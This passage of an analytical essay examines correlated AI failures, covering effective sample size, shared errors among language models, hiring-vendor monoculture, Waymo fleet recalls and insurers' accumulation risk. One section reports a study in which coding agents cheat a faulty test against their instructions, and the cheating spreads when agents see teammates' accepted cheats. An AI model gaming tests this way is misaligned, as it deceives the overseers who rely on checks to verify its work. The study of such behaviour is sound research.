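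Such records would make the dispute between the three views partly empirical. If groups with and without AI diverge over time, researchers can attribute delayed harm to AI even when they cannot say which individuals it affected. The Polish study tried to do this for lost skill, a harm with no event to report, which suggests that some diffuse harms can be measured. If linked records show nothing for harms that people plainly suffer, the sceptics' case becomes stronger. If the system that made fewer errors in a test also leaves fewer people harmed two years later, short comparisons deserve more trust than they do now.

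Some of these records have to be kept before the AI is introduced. The Polish researchers had a baseline of 28.4% only because the centres had kept records of their colonoscopies before installing it. A hospital that starts counting a year after its doctors begin using AI can still measure how well they perform without it, but it can't find out how well they performed before they started using it.

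## Correlated harms, and why many uses of one model are not many independent tests

A harm rate is an average, so even if it includes every late harm, it does not show whether harms occur a few at a time or all at once. A thousand doctors have different habits and training, so their mistakes mostly affect different patients in different weeks. If a thousand clinics use one AI model, a flaw in it can affect all of them on the same day.

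Suppose that 1,000 firms use AI, and that each has a 1% chance of a serious AI-related loss in any year. If the losses are independent, about 10 firms will have a serious loss each year, give or take 3. If every loss has the same cause, such as a faulty update to a model that all the firms use, then all 1,000 firms will have a serious loss in about one year out of 100, and none will in the other years.

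| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses per year | 10 | 10 |
| Most common result | 7 to 13 losses | No losses |
| Worst year in 100 | About 18 losses | 1,000 losses |
| Chance of ten years without a loss | Practically zero | 90% |

The harm rate is 1% per firm per year in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the danger of a shared cause, and a short record may not either. With one shared cause, ten years without a loss provide ten independent observations, which show only that the rate is probably below 26%. An analyst might mistake them for 10,000 independent firm-years, apply the rule of three and conclude that the rate was below 0.03%.

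Trout and colleagues' calculation that recorded incidents per use fell from 2023 to 2025 has the same limitation. We would expect three years without a failure that hit thousands of firms at once whether such failures happen once in 50 years or never.

### What a million failure-free uses are worth

Statisticians allow for related observations by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. For n uses that fall into groups of m, with a correlation of ρ (rho) between the outcomes of any two uses in the same group:

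effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A group might be all the uses by one customer, or all the requests of one kind. Every use counts in full if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, all the uses in a group succeed or fail together, so each group counts as a single observation. Clinical trial researchers make the same adjustment for patients who share a doctor.

For a million uses in groups of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.01:

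1,000,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.01) = 1,000,000 / 10.99 ≈ 91,000

With no failures in a million uses, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 per million if the uses were independent, and about 33 per million if they were equivalent to only 91,000 independent uses.

A correlation of 0.01 is strong when failures are rare. If one use in a group fails, each of the others has roughly a 1% chance of failing too, which is a thousand times the average rate of 10 per million. About ten of the other 999 uses would fail too, on average, which is why the million uses provide only as much information as an eleventh as many independent ones.

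| Correlation within groups of 1,000 | Effective uses out of a million | Upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 300 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Groups can also be much larger than 1,000. If all million uses belong to one group because they depend on the same model, a correlation of 0.01 leaves about 100 effective uses and an upper bound of 3%. A billion uses would still give only about 100 effective uses, because the effective sample size of a single group cannot exceed 1/ρ.

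A developer could fairly object that this is too harsh, because a million successes are excellent evidence about the next thousand uses of the same version on the same kinds of request. The higher bound applies to the long-run average, which includes future updates, customers and attacks. No one can estimate ρ from a record without failures, because such a record can't show whether failures would cluster. The value has to come from similar systems or from judgment.

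Comparing AI with people on the same task does not avoid the problem. In the 2025 version of Microsoft's diagnostic test, the human baseline came from 21 physicians and the AI result came from one system. Testing more cases would measure that system's average performance more precisely. But if a health service used the system everywhere, a blind spot that the cases had missed would affect every patient with the relevant condition. A group of 21 doctors is unlikely to share that blind spot completely.

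### Different models, same mistakes

Using several models would solve much of this if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Treating the nine models as one group gives:

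9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

So the nine models counted for about as much as two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and a "wrong" answer could mean siding with a large minority of people. But the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

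The correlation was only slightly lower between models from different developers (about 0.39) than between models from the same developer (about 0.44). The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap among far more models. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, answered by 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

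Some of this overlap probably comes from tempting wrong answers that would also fool people. It is more troubling that the more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the analysis accounted for some models having the same developer. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

More recent work still shows this overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. All three studies used tasks with a fixed list of answers, which makes it easy to see when two models make the same mistake. Errors in longer work, such as writing a program, may overlap less.

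### One screening vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a vendor that screened job applicants for many employers. Pymetrics scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. Between 2018 and 2022, its models assessed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. They did not recommend 42% of the applications, and employers usually rejected these without a human reading them.

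Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If rejections had been independent, each with a 42% chance, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. That calculation is crude because some positions are more selective than others, but the observed rates also exceeded the researchers' own baseline, which allows for those differences.

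The link is partly mechanical, because the vendor reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days and 42 of its models served more than one company. However, applicants also differ in ability, so even independent recruiters would repeatedly reject the weakest ones.

Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections clustered about as much as chance would predict. The experimenters had made the applications about equally appealing, which weakens the contrast because it removed the differences in ability that lead recruiters to agree. Rejections did cluster among people whom one vendor screened, but it is unclear how much of the clustering the vendor caused.

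The clustering also had limits. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant passed at least 52. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected everywhere. They would have needed 10 if decisions were independent.

A 42% rejection rate could mean that everybody is turned down fairly often or that some people are turned down everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) borrows the phrase "algorithmic blackballing" for the second case. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with an expected 0.3% if preferences had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably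 unsuited to the job.

The same researchers found that sharing a model has some benefits for applicants. In a simulated market where every employer had one job to fill, the people hired got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. A shared model can leave the number of people hired unchanged while concentrating the rejections on fewer people.

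### Cheating that spreads between agents

Errors can also coincide because AI agents copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each of which included a faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to fit it, which its instructions forbade.

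When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of one another's work. When that record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Someone who had tested only single agents would have expected about 7% to cheat in teams too. Testing more agents alone would have made that estimate more precise, but it would not have shown how the shared record affects cheating.

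Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated on the first problem reached 30% within a few rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These networks used only one model, and the experimenter supplied the first cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The results also differ greatly between models. In all 84 trials, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying an accepted cheat, which would put its cheating rate below about 3.5% if the trials were independent. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models cheat more may depend on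 the setting.

Warnings also spread through teams. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Rejecting the cheat was less effective. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

### One fault across a fleet of robotaxis

Waymo's crash rates are far below those of human drivers, and most of its crashes can reasonably be treated as independent because they happen on different streets and other drivers often cause them. That assumption fits its recent freeway incidents less well. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, in November 2026. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the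 vehicles behind them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Three Waymos that drive into the same closure count as three incidents, but they provide little more evidence than one, because the same software made the same mistake at the same barriers. That mistake is evidence about every car that runs the software. Human drivers sometimes follow one another into a closed lane too, but a driver's mistake near Burlingame is hardly evidence about drivers in Phoenix.

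According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The resulting recall appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. A second recall, for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, also appears to cover the whole fleet.

None of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they add nothing to Waymo's crash rate. The main comparisons with human drivers also leave out freeways. A fault can be present in every car and not show up in the crash figures until there are workers in the closed lane.

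### Whether one fix reaches every car

Shared software has an advantage that human drivers lack, which is that one correction can reach the whole fleet. The harm from a fault depends on both how widely it spreads and how long it lasts:

harm from a fault = systems affected × harm per system per day × days until a fix works

A fault in shared software affects more systems but can be fixed much sooner. Drunk driving is a well-known fault in human drivers, but no update can remove it.

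Waymo's record on fixes is mixed. The recall over police signals followed a collision in which an officer directed a Waymo car and was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, about two weeks before filing it.

Construction zones have been harder. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes an earlier recall, in June, for the same kind of fault. KQED quotes the state regulator as saying that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents on 18 May. Six months later, Waymo was still working on a remedy. Federal investigators are also asking whether a late-2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school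 buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal, most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

So an update can reach every car quickly without solving the problem. But Waymo could withdraw all its cars from freeways while it looked for a solution, and no authority could do that with every human driver who misreads a lane closure. This supports the argument for shared software, but only if somebody notices the fault. Robotaxis in a construction site are easy to notice, whereas an AI system that overlooked one type of tumour might do so for years, in every hospital that used it, before the missed cancers appeared.

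An update can also be the shared cause. Trout and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more agreeable. OpenAI reversed it a week later, after many users found the model sycophantic. They still think the rapid turnover of AI software offers some protection, because a hidden flaw has less time to harm people than a toxic chemical does. However, faulty code written by a model can stay in use after the model is replaced.

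### How insurers limit accumulation

Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that one cause will produce many claims. A property insurer can reduce it by covering houses in many regions, so that no single storm damages them all. Spreading AI policies across countries and industries helps much less if the policyholders all depend on the same few models.

Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. Elsewhere in the report, they describe this figure as the companies' share of the business market for access to models through an online interface. These measures differ because a firm that runs an open model on its own computers deploys AI without buying such access. Dependence on the three companies is large by either measure.

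A variation on the 1,000-firm example shows why this matters to an insurer. Suppose three providers serve 267 firms each, and the other 199 firms have independent losses. Each provider has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that harms all its customers, so every firm's risk is still 1%. In about 97 years out of 100, no provider fails and about 2 firms have losses. In the other three years, a provider fails and about 270 firms have losses.

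The average is still 10 losses a year. But to survive all but the worst year in 100, the insurer needs enough money for about 270 losses, whereas 18 would be enough if the firms were independent. Holding fifteen times as much capital is expensive, so the insurer has to charge more for the same average loss.

The example assumes that a provider's failure harms every customer. Trout and colleagues give two reasons why it might not: each provider offers several models with different weaknesses, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps in an outage, when everybody can see that the main model is down, but it helps less with wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. Results from Kohli and from Kim and colleagues also suggest that the second model would often make the same mistake.

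Losses can also accumulate without any fault in a model. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on. A court ruling that widened liability for AI could expose many policyholders to claims at once, even if their software had not changed.

So far insurers have relied mainly on exclusions and low limits. An exclusion might remove cover for losses that follow a widespread outage at a model provider, and specialist AI policies pay out at most $50 million. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These measures protect the insurer, but they leave a policyholder without cover when its suppliers and customers may be in trouble too.

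Exclusions can also be hard to apply. An insurer that excludes failures of the underlying model has to show that the model caused the loss, rather than the customer's setup. Trout and colleagues say this is often impossible without proper technical logs. They recommend that insurers reward customers who meet a technical standard that requires such controls. They disclose that the lead author's employer develops one such standard.

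Many insurers may not know how much risk they have already accumulated. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in older policies that don't mention AI or charge for it.

Insurance policies must also define a single loss, because many limit the payout for each loss. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. A policy covering AI may need to specify whether a thousand false answers caused by one bad dataset are one loss or a thousand. This resembles the choice of ρ in the effective sample size, except that the parties can agree on it in advance by contract.

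### What catastrophe models add, and how much is judgment

Insurers use catastrophe models when the loss record is too short to include the worst years. A hurricane model simulates thousands of possible storms, estimates the damage each would do to the insured buildings and applies the terms of the policies. The resulting distribution of yearly losses shows the bad years as well as the average. Insurers also model large cyberattacks and cloud outages this way. Trout and colleagues say that much of the equivalent for AI does not exist yet, and they call on risk-modelling firms to build it.

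In an invented scenario, a provider that serves 270 of an insurer's customers releases a faulty update. Before the provider fixes it, 20% of those customers suffer a loss, at an average of $2 million each:

270 × 0.2 × $2 million = $108 million

The insurer could find the number of customers by asking which models they use, although Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically. It could base the 20% and the $2 million loosely on past outages and software faults. But it would have to estimate how often such an update will happen almost entirely by judgment. The expected cost is about $2.2 million a year if it happens once in 50 years, and about $0.2 million if it happens once in 500. The insurer can therefore use the scenario to check whether it would survive the event, but the scenario is a poor guide to the premium.

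Judgment can work well. Trout and colleagues point out that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy despite very little data, and they give much of the credit to on-site inspections and specialist engineers. But an AI model may be replaced within months of an inspection, while a reactor stays much the same for decades. Even past losses can be hard to estimate. Claims Journal, in a November 2026 headline, put the insured losses from a Microsoft outage at $100 million to $700 million.

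Failures that spread between agents are the hardest to model, and Trout and colleagues doubt that more than fifty people in the world study them full-time. A modeller could start from the 44% and 2% that Vaid measured, but those figures come from one model working on programming problems with a faulty test. It would be just as reasonable to start from Claude Opus 5.5, which copied none of the cheats it saw, and predict almost no spread.
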